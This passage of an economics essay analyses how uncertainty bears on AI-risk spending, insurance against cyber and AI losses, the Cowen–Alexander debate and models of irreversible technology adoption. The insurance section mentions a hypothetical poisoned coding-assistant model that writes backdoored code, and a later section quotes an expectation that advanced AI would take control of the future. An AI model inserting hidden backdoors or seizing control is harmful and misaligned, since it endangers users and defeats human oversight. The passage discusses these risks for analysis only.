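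Whether this uncertainty is a reason to spend more or less depends on how much protection society is buying. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) models an AI company whose safety research reduces a monthly hazard exponentially, as in Jones's model. In a scenario based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, research must cut the hazard 57-fold to meet a regulator's limit, which corresponds to an αNx of about 4. If research is equally likely to be half or one and a half times as productive as expected, the same effort leaves an average hazard nearly four times as high as it would if productivity were certain to match expectations. The gain from a little more research also roughly doubles, so uncertainty is a reason to do more research in this scenario.

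Gan's regulator promises to limit both the hazard and the delay to AI development, rather than averaging over the possibilities. With the delay capped at a year, it can keep both promises only if research is at least 57% as productive as expected. In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan finds that committing to fixed shares of computing power before knowing how safety research works has only a small downside in most of the cases tested. The exception is when safety research also makes AI more capable.

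The effect of doubt on expected loss also depends on which measure of effectiveness is held fixed. If total spending equals n years of GDP, the share of removable risk that remains is (1 − ξ)ⁿ. This share is concave in ξ when n is below 1 and convex when n is above 1.

| Total spending | Risk left if ξ is 50% | Average risk left if ξ is 10% or 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Half a year's GDP | 71% | 63% |
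| One year's GDP | 50% | 50% |
| Two years' GDP | 25% | 41% |

Jones's function also assumes that spending can't increase the risk. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude), an Effective Altruism Forum post about the paper, feared that suddenly spending $100 billion a year could increase it, and noted that people in the field already accuse one another of doing so. If αNx were equally likely to be 1 or −1, the removable risk would average 154% of its original level, even though αNx would average zero.

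### How the model counts the cost

The 15.8% figure fails a simple check. In slides from August 2025, Jones notes that spending a year's GDP lowers the baseline risk from 1% to 0.75%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, but a year's GDP is about $85,000 per person. Yet optimal spending in the model totals almost 1.6 years' GDP.

The mismatch arises because Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption but counts the cost of ten years of spending as if it lasted only one year. Counting all ten years divides the right side of the equation by ten. At x = 0 it is then 0.42, which is less than 1, so the best level of spending at Jones's baseline risk of 1% is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile only if the risk exceeds about 2.4%. At 5%, the lower of the two median estimates that Jones cites from a survey of AI researchers, large spending is still justified,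 and the best level is 8.3% of GDP.

With the cost corrected, averaging the best choices can favor spending when the best single choice is zero. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk is 10%, and otherwise there is none. The best spending is 15.8% in the first case and zero in the second, which averages 1.6%. This average is positive only because spending can't be negative. But the mean risk is 1%, so a planner who must choose one level of spending for both cases should spend nothing.

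Jones has continued to defend the original results. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that Jones puts optimal spending at 1% of GDP or more, which is over $310 billion a year. Jones makes a smaller claim in his slides *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), that $100 billion a year is easy to justify. Over ten years this would cost each American about $2,900, so if a life is valued at $10 million, the spending would have to lower the risk by about 0.03 percentage points to break even. Jones's baseline function gives a reduction of about 0.012 points. The claim therefore holds only if early spending is two and a half times as effective as the baseline assumes, or the removable risk is two and a half times as large.

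### Objections from other economists

Lashkari questions whether society can choose its safety spending separately from how fast it develops AI, since most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect development. Total investment in AI was about 1% of US GDP, so it is hard to picture spending 15.8% on safety as an addition to existing research. He also finds the comparison with Covid-19 weak, because the pandemic's deaths and the cost of preventing them were much clearer.

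Lashkari also cites critics who say that the survey's funding and wording encouraged high estimates of the risk. If they are right, δ₀ should be lower. Widening its range around the same mean would not address their criticism, because expected wellbeing is linear in δ₀. However, Jones leaves out catastrophes that people would survive, such as mass unemployment or extreme concentration of power, and including them could raise the value of prevention.

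Lashkari also asks whether the planner should prepare for the worst plausible model instead of averaging across models. Doing so would not necessarily raise spending. If only the size of the risk is uncertain, the worst case in Jones's range is a 2% risk, and the planner spends 23.2%. But if spending might remove none of the risk, that is the worst case at every level of spending, so the planner spends nothing.

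Jones also notes that society will learn about the danger as it adopts AI. A planner who can wait for better evidence may want to spend less now and adjust later. The average of the best choices would correctly predict average spending if the planner learned the truth before spending anything, but it doesn't if the planner must commit today.

Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on the paper, accepts that society should invest much more but doubts that it will. She compares AI with asteroids. By her rough estimate, about $3 billion of US spending halved the risk that an asteroid would kill the US population over ten years, cutting it by 1.2 in 100,000. This implies a value of only about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for a life ten years from now. People may care less about extinction than the sum of individual deaths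 would suggest, or they may misjudge small probabilities. Countries can also rely on others to pay, because reducing either risk protects everyone. Of these three explanations, only the first would be a reason to lower the value the model places on preventing extinction.

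## Insuring cyber and AI losses

An insurer must price losses before they happen, and its position closely fits the argument from uncertainty. It may pay no claims and keep the whole premium, but claims could reach any amount unless the contract limits them. Insurers therefore usually set a limit, and with one in place, more uncertainty can lower the amount they expect to pay instead of raising it.

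### A payout with a floor and a ceiling

Suppose a contract pays the part of a loss that lies between 10 and 20. The policyholder bears the first 10, the insurer pays up to the next 10, and anything above 20 falls on the policyholder again. For a loss of x,

payout = max(0, x − 10) − max(0, x − 20).

The payout bends upward at 10, just as max(0, x) does at zero, and bends downward at 20. An error of 6 in either direction, with equal probability, has these effects:

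| Estimated loss | Payout if the estimate is exact | Possible losses | Expected payout with the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 2 or 14 | (0 + 4) / 2 = 2 |
| 15 | 5 | 9 or 21 | (0 + 10) / 2 = 5 |
| 20 | 10 | 14 or 26 | (4 + 10) / 2 = 7 |

The limit doesn't reduce the loss itself. In the last row the average loss is still 20, but the policyholder expects to bear 13 of it instead of 10. The error raises the policyholder's expected loss by as much as it lowers the insurer's.

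### Limits across a whole book

An August 2026 article by Gen Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers), describes a hypothetical portfolio of 10,000 cyber policies. Each policy has a $2 million limit, and annual premiums total $150 million. About 200 policyholders a year suffer an isolated incident that costs $250,000 on average, so ordinary claims come to $50 million a year. But 4,000 of the policyholders use the same AI coding assistant. If someone poisoned the underlying model so that the assistant wrote code with a hidden backdoor, all 4,000 might claim at once, for up to $8 billion.

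Gen Re argues that nobody can estimate the probability of such an event because nothing like it has happened at scale, so the insurer should bound the loss in the contract. The insurer can set a sub-limit, which is a lower limit for one type of loss. A sub-limit of $100,000 per policy for failures of a shared software supplier cuts the maximum loss from $8 billion to $400 million. The insurer can also exclude a type of loss altogether. Lloyd's of London requires standalone cyber-attack policies written in its market to exclude state-backed attacks.

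Calculating these bounds takes only counts, limits and premiums, but the insurer still needs some view of the shared failure's yearly probability. It has $100 million of premium left after ordinary claims. If every affected policy paid its full limit, the failure would cost $8 billion, and the remaining premium would cover the expected cost only at probabilities up to 1.25%. With the sub-limit, it would be enough at any probability up to 25%. The sub-limit therefore makes the price much less sensitive to the unknown probability.

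Reinsurers protect themselves in a similar way. In most cyber reinsurance, the reinsurer takes a fixed share of the premiums and the claims. Many of these contracts have a loss-ratio cap, which limits the reinsurer's payments, generally to about 300% of the premium it received. Suppose a reinsurer takes half of Gen Re's imaginary book, receiving $75 million of premium, with a cap of $225 million. If the coding assistant fails and the sub-limit applies, total claims are $450 million and the reinsurer's half just reaches the cap. Without the sub-limit, claims could reach $8.05 billion, and the insurer would pay all but $225 million of that.

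Eling, Ibragimov and Ning (2023), in *Time dynamics of cyber risk*, also report that insurers mostly offer less than $1 million of cyber cover, and they cite evidence that over 90% of cyber losses are uninsured. They attribute this partly to the fat tail of cyber losses.

### How fat the tail is

In a Pareto distribution whose smallest possible loss is 1, the probability that a loss exceeds x is x^(−a), where a is the tail exponent. The mean is the area under this curve, plus 1 for the stretch from 0 to 1:

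E[L] = 1 + ∫₁^∞ x^(−a) dx = a/(a − 1).

This holds when a is above 1. When a is 1 or less, the integral is infinite, and so is the expected loss.

The mean loss, a/(a − 1), is convex in the exponent a, so uncertainty about the exponent raises expected loss if the average exponent stays the same. A known exponent of 2 gives a mean of 2. If the exponent is equally likely to be 1.1 or 2.9, the mean is either 11 or 1.5, and the expected loss is 6.3. Any chance of an exponent of 1 or less makes the expected loss infinite, much as an unknown spread does in Weitzman's dismal theorem.

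A limit keeps the expected payout finite for every exponent. The table assumes that the insurer pays the whole loss up to the limit.

| Limit | Exponent known to be 2 | Equally likely to be 1.1 or 2.9 | Exponent known to be 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.90 | 2.29 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.99 | 3.11 | 10.9 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 3.76 | 24.1 |
| None | 2.00 | 6.26 | Infinite |

Raising the policy limit from 10 to 1,000 increases an insurer's expected payout by only 5% if the exponent is 2, but multiplies it by more than five if the exponent is 0.7.

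Most estimates for cyber losses are below 1. Eling and colleagues used two databases of publicly reported incidents, Advisen and SAS, and separated malicious incidents from those caused by negligence. Their preferred estimates for financial losses are:

| Data | Large losses used | Tail exponent | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisen, malicious | 87 | 0.90 | 0.63 to 1.17 |
| Advisen, negligent | 34 | 0.64 | 0.33 to 0.94 |
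| SAS, malicious | 67 | 0.97 | 0.64 to 1.29 |
| SAS, negligent | 43 | 1.15 | 0.66 to 1.64 |

Three of the four intervals include 1, so these data are not enough to determine whether the expected loss is finite. When Eling and colleagues measured incidents by the number of records or accounts affected, the tails were even fatter, with exponents between 0.43 and 0.82.

*Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) also finds that cyber losses mostly have infinite means, regardless of business sector. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024), a review, cites tail exponents of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses. It also lists exponents close to or below 1 for some fire, marine and commercial property losses, which insurers have covered for much longer than cyber losses.

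Pooling risks makes an extreme average loss more likely when the tail exponent is below 1. The average of n independent Pareto losses with exponent a exceeds a very high level x mainly when one of them exceeds nx, which has a probability of about n(nx)^(−a). This is n^(1−a) times the probability that a single loss exceeds x. With 100 policies and an exponent of 2, the average is a hundred times less likely than a single loss to exceed x. With an exponent of 0.7, it is about four times more likely. Eling and colleagues warn that this can trap insurers in a situation where none offers cover. Capping the payout on each policy restores the benefit of pooling, provided the claims are independent.

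The estimates depend heavily on how researchers treat the few largest losses. Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity*, applied several methods to 3,792 incidents from Advisen. Some methods trimmed the most extreme losses because it is doubtful that companies lost as much as reported. Depending on the method, premiums ranged from affordable to so high that the risk would be uninsurable.

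French police data give a less alarming result. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) analyses 208,037 complaints to the gendarmerie and finds that losses have a very heavy tail but a finite mean. Most of the complaints came from individuals, often victims of fraud, so they are weak evidence about losses to large companies. The researchers also checked the 1,100 largest amounts by hand and found that the most common error was a missing decimal point, which could turn €500.00 into €50,000.

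The most dangerous events for an insurer hit many policyholders at once. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, used a language model to find more than 150 such events in insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. They measured each event by its number of victims because policy limits hide the full financial loss. The fitted tail exponent was 0.74, so an event ten times as large is about 5.5 times as rare. An exponent below 1 implies an infinite mean, but a lognormal distribution, which always has a finite mean, fitted about as well. The infinite mean therefore comes from extending the power law far beyond any event in the data.

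Henderson and colleagues refitted the curve to 10,000 resampled versions of the data. The estimated waiting time for a loss of about $200 billion averaged 206 years, and they considered this risk manageable for the insurance industry. But an insurer needs the average yearly probability, which is higher than 1 in 206 because 1/T is convex in the waiting time T. If the waiting time were equally likely to be 50 or 362 years, for example, it would average 206 years, but the yearly probability would average 1 in 88. The actual estimates varied more than this, with a standard deviation of 621 years.

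### Planning for the worst model

An insurer can plan for the highest expected loss that any plausible model gives, instead of averaging over models. If the tail exponent may be 1.1 or 2.9, the highest expected loss is 11, while the average is 6.3. Greater uncertainty adds models to the set, which can never lower the highest expected loss. For the contract that pays losses between 10 and 20, possible losses of 14 and 26 give an average payout of 7, but the higher of the two payouts is 10.

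The rule needs a test for which models are plausible. A common test uses relative entropy, which measures how far an alternative model is from a reference model. If the reference gives losses the density f and the alternative gives them the density g, the relative entropy is

D = ∫ g(x) log(g(x)/f(x)) dx.

It is zero when the two agree, and it grows as the alternative gives more probability to losses that the reference treats as rare. Breuer and Csiszár (2013), in *Measuring Distribution Model Risk*, worked out the worst expectation among all models with D no greater than a chosen k. Written for losses, it is the smallest value, over all positive θ, of

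(k + log E₀[exp(θL)]) / θ,

where E₀ is the average under the reference model.

Jensen's inequality shows why no model in the set can exceed this. Writing E for the average under the alternative model, and using the fact that the logarithm is concave,

log E₀[exp(θL)] = log E[exp(θL) f/g] ≥ θE[L] − D.

Since D is at most k, E[L] is at most (k + log E₀[exp(θL)])/θ for every positive θ. Breuer and Csiszár show that the smallest of these bounds is exact.

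If the reference model is normal with mean m and standard deviation s, the worst expected loss is m + s√(2k), so a k of 0.02 adds a fifth of a standard deviation. For a contract that pays $10 million with a probability of 1%, a k of 0.01 allows the probability to rise to about 2.7%, which raises the expected payout from $100,000 to about $270,000. The expected payout can't exceed the $10 million limit, however large k is.

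If the loss has a fat tail and no limit, the worst expected loss is infinite for every positive k because E₀[exp(θL)] is infinite for every positive θ. Weitzman's price is infinite for the same reason.

A Pareto loss with an exponent of 2 has a mean of 2 and exceeds a million with a probability of one in a trillion. An alternative model that raises this probability to one in a thousand, and scales down the other probabilities so that the total remains one, has a relative entropy of about 0.02 and an expected loss of over 1,000. Raising the probability of losses above a trillion to one in a million instead gives a relative entropy of about 0.00004 and an expected loss of over a million. Raising the probability of even larger losses can make the expected loss arbitrarily large, however small the allowed relative entropy.

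Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer (2015), in *What's in a ball?*, show that the worst-case expected loss can be infinite even with a lognormal reference model when relative entropy measures the distance between models. Polynomial divergence penalises extra probability in the tail more heavily. With a Pareto reference whose exponent is 2, one version of it admits only power-law tails with exponents above 1.33, so the worst case is finite. But if the reference is lognormal, polynomial divergence excludes power-law tails entirely. Kruse and colleagues designed an intermediate measure that admits power-law tails but keeps the worst expected loss finite. Whether the worst case is infinite can therefore depend on the analyst's choice of distance measure, which the loss data don't determine.

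Recent theoretical work on insurers often uses relative entropy as a penalty instead of a strict bound. In *Optimal Dividend, Reinsurance, and Capital Injection for Collaborating Business Lines* (2026), the insurer plans its dividends, reinsurance and capital for the worst model after subtracting such a penalty. *Robust Investment-Driven Insurance Pricing and Liquidity Management* (2026) applies the same idea to premiums. Its worst case changes only the average trend of the insurance and financial risks, so it leaves out fat tails and the problem they cause.

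### Higher premiums for unclear probabilities

Insurers charge more when they are unsure of a probability. *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better Than Conflicting Expertise?* reports an experiment in which American insurers priced cover for floods, hurricanes and house fires. They asked for higher premiums when experts agreed only on a range of probabilities, or when each group of experts gave a different precise figure, than when they were given one precise probability. According to *Ambiguity and Insurance*, insurers may also limit cover or refuse to sell it when the probability is unclear, although much of the academic evidence comes from surveys about hypothetical contracts.

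Uncertainty about the chance of a claim can raise premiums without raising the expected loss. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 policies, each with an independent 1% chance of a claim. It expects 100 claims, and the actual number will usually be within about 20 of that. If all the policies instead share the same unknown chance, equally likely to be 0% or 2%, the insurer still expects 100 claims, but it will face either none or about 200. It must hold much more capital to survive the bad case, and policyholders pay for that capital through their premiums.

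### Insurers and AI liability

In late 2025, several large American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from standard liability policies. aicentral's *The coverage gap* names AIG, WR Berkley and Great American. WR Berkley's proposed wording would exclude claims tied to any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG said it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions but wanted the option to use them later.

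In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the American market, released exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury caused by generative AI from general liability policies. Insurers can choose whether to use it, and Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) argues that many traditional policies still cover AI losses. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* predicts that exclusions will spread to other types of policy, including those that protect company directors.

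Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* reports that leading cyber insurers, by contrast, now explicitly cover security failures caused by AI, though often with a low sub-limit. A company with $5 million of cyber cover might receive only $500,000 for an AI claim. Some insurers also exclude events in which one AI failure affects many customers at once.

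AI developers want far more cover than they can buy. According to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, from October 2026, specialist AI insurers think the largest developers' potential liabilities run to tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. Munich Re's policy for errors by AI models covers at most $50 million. The head of Testudo, another AI insurer, said that cover worth billions does not exist, and some people in the industry want a government backstop.

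An executive at the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 10,000 claims arising from one AI provider's error. Suppose 10,000 policies each have a one in a thousand chance of a $1 million claim in any year. The expected annual cost is $10 million whether or not the claims are related. If they are independent, the insurer pays about ten claims a year. If they all depend on the same AI model, it usually pays nothing but has a one in a thousand chance of owing $10 billion. An insurer could reasonably cover the independent risks and refuse the related ones, so a refusal to cover AI does not necessarily mean that it expects higher losses on average.

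Insurers can also have commercial reasons for exclusions. Jones Day notes that insurers are trying to sell AI cover as a separate product, which is easier once ordinary policies exclude AI losses. The growth in lawsuits is more direct evidence about expected loss than the exclusions are. Infosecurity Magazine reports that AI-related lawsuits rose nearly tenfold between 2021 and 2025, but AI use also grew over that period, and the number of lawsuits doesn't show how much they will cost.

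The price of limited cover would reveal a little more. If an insurer charged $1 million a year for a policy with a $50 million limit, it would presumably expect to pay out less than $1 million a year, which would put its estimate of the chance of a full payout below 2%. But the insurer would pay the same $50 million for a $60 million loss as for a $60 billion one, so the premium would not show how far losses might exceed the limit.

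## Cowen and Alexander on whether ignorance about AI is reassuring

Insurers who can't estimate their losses from AI limit their cover or refuse to sell it. The economist Tyler Cowen instead argued for going ahead with AI. In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, a March 2023 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, he wrote that nobody can foresee its long-term effects and that "we should take the plunge". Yet in 2006 he had called variance the enemy in the debate over climate change.

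Cowen argued partly from history that when printing and fossil fuels were new, people had little idea of the changes to come. The printing press made the scientific revolution possible, but it also spread the writings of Hitler and Mao. Cowen thought that anyone replaying history would still want it. He concluded that the right attitude to AI is "radical agnosticism", in which every specific scenario, including extinction, is unlikely. He also suspected that long discussions of AI make people too pessimistic, because destruction is easier to describe than the many ways a society might adapt.

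Cowen imagined a critic asking whether he would board a plane without knowing if it could land. He answered that nobody could stay on the ground, because the long period of American dominance and slow technological change was ending anyway. He thought China might set the terms if America waited, and he saw no prospect of an international agreement. He also thought AI might help with other existential risks. He still favoured alignment research and had funded some of it.

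### The safe uncertainty fallacy

The blogger Scott Alexander replied the same month in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on Astral Codex Ten. He reduced Cowen's argument to the claim that because nobody has any idea how AI will go, it will be fine. Alexander put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, so he too thought humanity would probably survive, but he objected to the inference. He tested it by imagining a 100-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. Nobody would know what it would do, and few people would find that reassuring.

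Alexander looked for a missing premise that would make the inference work. He suggested that Cowen might have been relying on a low base rate, because about a hundred major inventions have appeared since the start of farming and none has killed everyone. But one could also count the dozen or so times that a more intelligent human species has replaced its predecessor, which suggests a base rate near 100%. We can't choose between these comparisons on the basis of our ignorance about AI.

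Another possible premise is that extinction is only one of many outcomes. If the starship's visit could end in 100 ways, and only one of them kills everyone, counting the endings gives a 1% chance of extinction only if all 100 are equally likely. Under that assumption, anyone could halve the estimate by thinking of 100 more harmless endings. Similarly, Cowen's claim that every specific scenario is unlikely doesn't show that extinction is unlikely. With 200 scenarios at 0.5% each, the total risk is 1% if two of them end in extinction and 30% if 60 do.

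Alexander then proposed that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement, such as the nonsense claim that "bloxors" are "greeblic", should give it a probability of 50%. This rule also depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Extinction, a great improvement in human life and little change are mutually exclusive, but applying the rule to each separately gives probabilities that add up to 150%.

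Cowen replied in *Thursday assorted links*, calling Alexander's post a "gross misrepresentation". He complained that Alexander had ignored his main point, which was that AI was coming anyway, as well as his argument about China and the possibility that people can make AI safer only by seeing more of it. The complaint is partly fair because these are claims about the available choices, and the starship example doesn't address them, since nobody chooses whether the starship comes.

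But they are also forecasts. Cowen had written that people can imperfectly predict the short-term effects of a new technology, which may cover the next few years of Chinese and American policy. His expectation that the benefits of AI will considerably outweigh the harms goes beyond the short term, and if nobody can foresee those effects, neither can he.

### What to believe if the model is wrong

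Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who shares Cowen's enthusiasm for most technology, replied that the danger doesn't depend on any specific scenario. If people build systems that are smarter and faster than humans, can copy themselves, and pursue goals, he expects those systems to take control of the future somehow. He thinks most of the results would be terrible for people, so not knowing how the systems would take control is little reassurance.

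This answers Cowen's point about specific scenarios well, but it relies on a claim about how advanced AI would behave, not on ignorance. Mowshowitz also argued from ignorance, pointing out that most possible arrangements of matter contain little that people value. He was treating the arrangements as equally likely, the same mistake as giving the starship a 1% chance of killing everyone.

The formula that Ord and colleagues applied to the collider shows what both sides need. Let p be the probability of catastrophe according to someone's own reasoning, and f the probability if that reasoning is flawed. If there is an even chance of a flaw, the overall probability is the average of p and f:

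| Own estimate, p | Overall if f is 1% | Overall if f is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.5% | 26% |
| 90% | 45.5% | 70% |

Doubt lowers three of the four estimates and raises the other. An estimate close to zero, like the collider's, can't fall much, but most people in this debate put the chance of an AI catastrophe well above zero. Whether doubt should reassure them depends on f, which they can't determine from ignorance alone.

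Ngo (2023), in *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, attributes some of the disagreement to different habits of reporting probabilities. Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, usually means uncertainty that nobody can put a probability on. Ngo uses the term for flaws and gaps in people's understanding of the world that they can't account for directly. For example, someone trying to predict 200 years ago whether physics would be the fastest-moving science in 2023 could not have thought of computer science. Ngo believes people can still estimate the size of such gaps, for instance from how many of their earlier predictions came true.

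Some people report the probability their model implies, while others first adjust it for possible gaps in the model. If someone in the first group says the chance of catastrophe is 90%, a listener in the second group hears an implausible claim to foresee the future, and the two end up arguing about foresight instead of AI. Ngo suggests saying "I see vanishingly few plausible paths by which we survive", which describes the model and lets listeners make their own adjustment.

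Ngo also suggests giving three numbers, such as 60% for catastrophe, 10% for survival and 30% for Knightian uncertainty. In practice, people often add the third number to whichever side they think does not have the burden of proof. Someone who thinks the pessimists must prove their case would then report a 60% risk, while someone who thinks developers must prove that AI is safe would report 90%. Ngo admits that this practice is unprincipled, but it may explain how the same ignorance can reassure one person and alarm another.

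Commenters on Ngo's post disagreed about whether better communication would help. One read Cowen as defending deliberate optimism about the unknown on the grounds that it has worked in the past. Another said that being unable to predict AI made him more pessimistic, because engineers will find a system harder to control if they can't predict basic facts about it, such as when it will understand its own situation. On this argument, ignorance raises the risk by making accidents more likely, not through any rule for averaging.

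In April 2023 Cowen asked why nobody had published a formal model of the danger from AI in a leading scientific journal. He thought someone should be able to model the basic mechanics if the risk were even 30%. Marginal Revolution (2023) printed a reply from Ngo, who then worked on governance at OpenAI. Ngo doubted that a formal model would help much, because anyone who finds the danger credible should want more research whether they put the risk at 10% or 90%. That is reasonable for research, which costs little compared with what is at stake, but a long halt to AI development might be justified at 90% and not at 10%.

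### Two actions with uncertain costs

A choice between actions depends on the difference in their expected losses, and slowing AI would also cause losses by delaying new medicines and faster growth. Cowen (2023), in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, adds a loss of freedom, because he thinks the people most worried about AI would give the state too much power to reduce a risk that is far from certain. Some evidence suggests that caution can slow medicine. Gans (2024) cites a finding that patenting on implants fell by 35% after more companies faced possible liability for faulty products.

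These losses could be large. In one version of Jones's growth model, AI halves an annual death rate of 1%. An additional 0.5% of the population would then die for each year of delay. To save as many people now alive, a year's delay would have to lower the probability of extinction by half a percentage point. Both sides of this comparison are linear, so only the averages matter.

Uncertainty can change the answer when losses are convex. Let x measure how hard advanced AI is to control. Suppose going ahead brings a loss of x², while slowing down brings a loss of 10 + x²/2. The 10 stands for forgone growth and cures, and slowing down halves the harm from AI.

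| Difficulty, x | Expected loss from going ahead | Expected loss from slowing down |
|---|---|---|
| 4 for certain | 16 | 18 |
| 2 or 6, equally likely | 20 | 20 |
| 0 or 8, equally likely | 32 | 26 |

Uncertainty raises both expected losses and reverses their order. Going ahead is better if x is certainly 4, but slowing down is better if x is equally likely to be 0 or 8.

The same numbers can support the opposite conclusion. Let x instead measure the severity of future pandemics, which AI could help to control. The loss from slowing down is then x², and the loss from going ahead is 10 + x²/2, where the 10 is harm done by AI. The last two columns of the table swap, so uncertainty becomes a reason to go ahead.

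The effect of uncertainty on the choice therefore depends on how the difference between the two losses curves, not only on whether the harm from AI is convex. In the first version the difference is x²/2 − 10, which is convex, so uncertainty counts against going ahead. If slowing down instead brought a loss of x² + 2, uncertainty would still raise both expected losses, but going ahead would always be better by 2. Preparing for the worst case still requires comparing the two actions, because each has a worst case.

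Mowshowitz gave an example, with numbers he did not endorse, in which humanity has a 50% chance of dying if America builds advanced AI quickly and a 75% chance if China builds it first. If those were the only two options, building quickly would be the better choice, but the risk would still be 50%. So Alexander could be right about the danger even if Cowen was right about what to do.

### Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

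Waiting can be worthwhile even if the loss is not convex. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, describe a planner who is not risk-averse and decides when each sector of the economy should adopt a powerful new technology. The technology may turn out to be harmful, and sectors already using it may be unable to stop.

Let the old technology produce Q_O in each sector and the new one αQ_N, where Q_O and Q_N measure their quality and α measures how well the new one suits the sector. The planner believes with probability μ that a disaster will eventually reveal the harm. If so, it arrives at a rate of λ a year. Each sector using the technology then has a probability η of being stuck with it, along with damage of δQ_N a year. The growth rates of the two technologies are g_O and g_N, and ρ is the discount rate. For damage at least as large as the new technology's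 output, a sector should adopt it when

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

The left side is the immediate gain in output. The right side is the annual chance of getting stuck times the present value of everything the sector would then lose.

If every sector could always switch back, η and the right side would both be zero, and the planner would adopt the technology as soon as it produced more. The case for delay therefore comes from irreversibility. The size of the damage, δ, enters the formula linearly, so only its average matters where the formula applies.

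As time passes without a disaster, the planner becomes more confident that none is coming. After t years, the odds of a disaster are multiplied by exp(−λt). Suppose the old technology always produces 1, while the new one starts at 1.5 and grows by 3% a year. Let the discount rate be 5%, α be 1, δ be 2, η be one half and λ be 10% a year. The planner would adopt the new technology immediately only if μ were below 10.5%. Starting from a μ of 20%, the planner waits a little under five years. By then μ has fallen to about 14%, and the technology has improved enough to justify that risk.

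Faster growth can strengthen the case for waiting. If the new technology grows by 4% a year instead of 3%, the planner adopts it immediately only if μ is below 5.9%, because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does proportionately more damage. The benefits also grow faster, but a short delay gives up little of their total value, much less than would be lost by getting stuck with the harm.

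They also assume that society learns about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. Cowen instead believes that people have to see more progress before they can make AI safer. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, an article about Gans's work, explains that this matters because the case for a pause depends on learning about the harms during it.

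For example, suppose a technology is equally likely to bring a gain of 10 or a permanent loss of 12. Adopting it now has an expected loss of 1, so never adopting it would be better. But suppose the planner can learn which outcome is coming by waiting a year, and the delay reduces the possible gain to 9. The planner can then wait and adopt the technology only if it is good, for an expected gain of 4.5. Waiting doesn't have this value if the planner learns nothing during the year.

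### Uncertainty in AI policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that forecasters have no comparable past events to count and no reliable theory from which to calculate the risk of existential catastrophe from AI. Astronomers can estimate the danger from large asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts, but there is no similar record for AI. Forecasters are left with personal judgment, and their estimates vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%. The median among expert forecasters was 0.38%.

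Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a forecaster's record can show whose estimate to trust. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the two answered different questions, it would take about 100 million forecasts, scored by a standard rule, to show reliably that the first was better. If they answered the same questions, it would take about 100,000. A test made up only of very rare events would take even fewer. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events and the forecasts are right, there is only a 5% chance that none of the events happens. It would be harder to find 300 events that resemble extinction from AI.

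Their argument about legitimacy doesn't depend on forecasting skill. They hold that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that stops companies from releasing AI models openly must be able to explain why, with more than a guess. This is a reason to demand better arguments for restrictions, but it doesn't show that the risk is low.

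A reader, Aryeh Englander, objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or would make matters worse. Englander accepted their advice to choose policies that suit a range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible, but he did not think this meant governments should leave AI development unrestricted.

How precise a risk estimate must be depends on the policy. Suppose a measure would halve the risk of a catastrophe, and the loss from a catastrophe would be 1,000 times the cost of the measure. The measure is worthwhile if the risk is above 0.2%, so the median forecaster and at least three quarters of the AI experts in the tournament should support it. If the loss would be only 50 times the cost, the risk must be above 4%, and the experts would be divided. The disagreement recorded in the International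 AI Safety Report 2026 about the chance of losing control of AI therefore matters much more for expensive measures than for cheap ones.

Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, argued that uncertainty is a reason for caution in a May 2026 lecture, *The economics of human extinction*. He warned that the true risk of extinction may be higher than the estimate available to policymakers. With so little evidence, it may also be lower. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect it is lower, partly because people who already fear AI are more likely to study its risks.

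Leigh added that society may face dangers nobody has imagined yet, just as nobody worried about nuclear weapons a century ago. This is a good reason to think a list of known dangers understates the total risk of extinction, but it doesn't show that the estimate for AI, which is already on the list, is too low.

His main reason for giving more weight to prevention was that extinction leaves "no chance to learn from failure and try again". This argument rests on irreversibility, so it doesn't require a convex loss. A society that delays AI unnecessarily can usually adopt it later, though too late for people who die in the meantime, whereas an extinct society can't correct its mistake.

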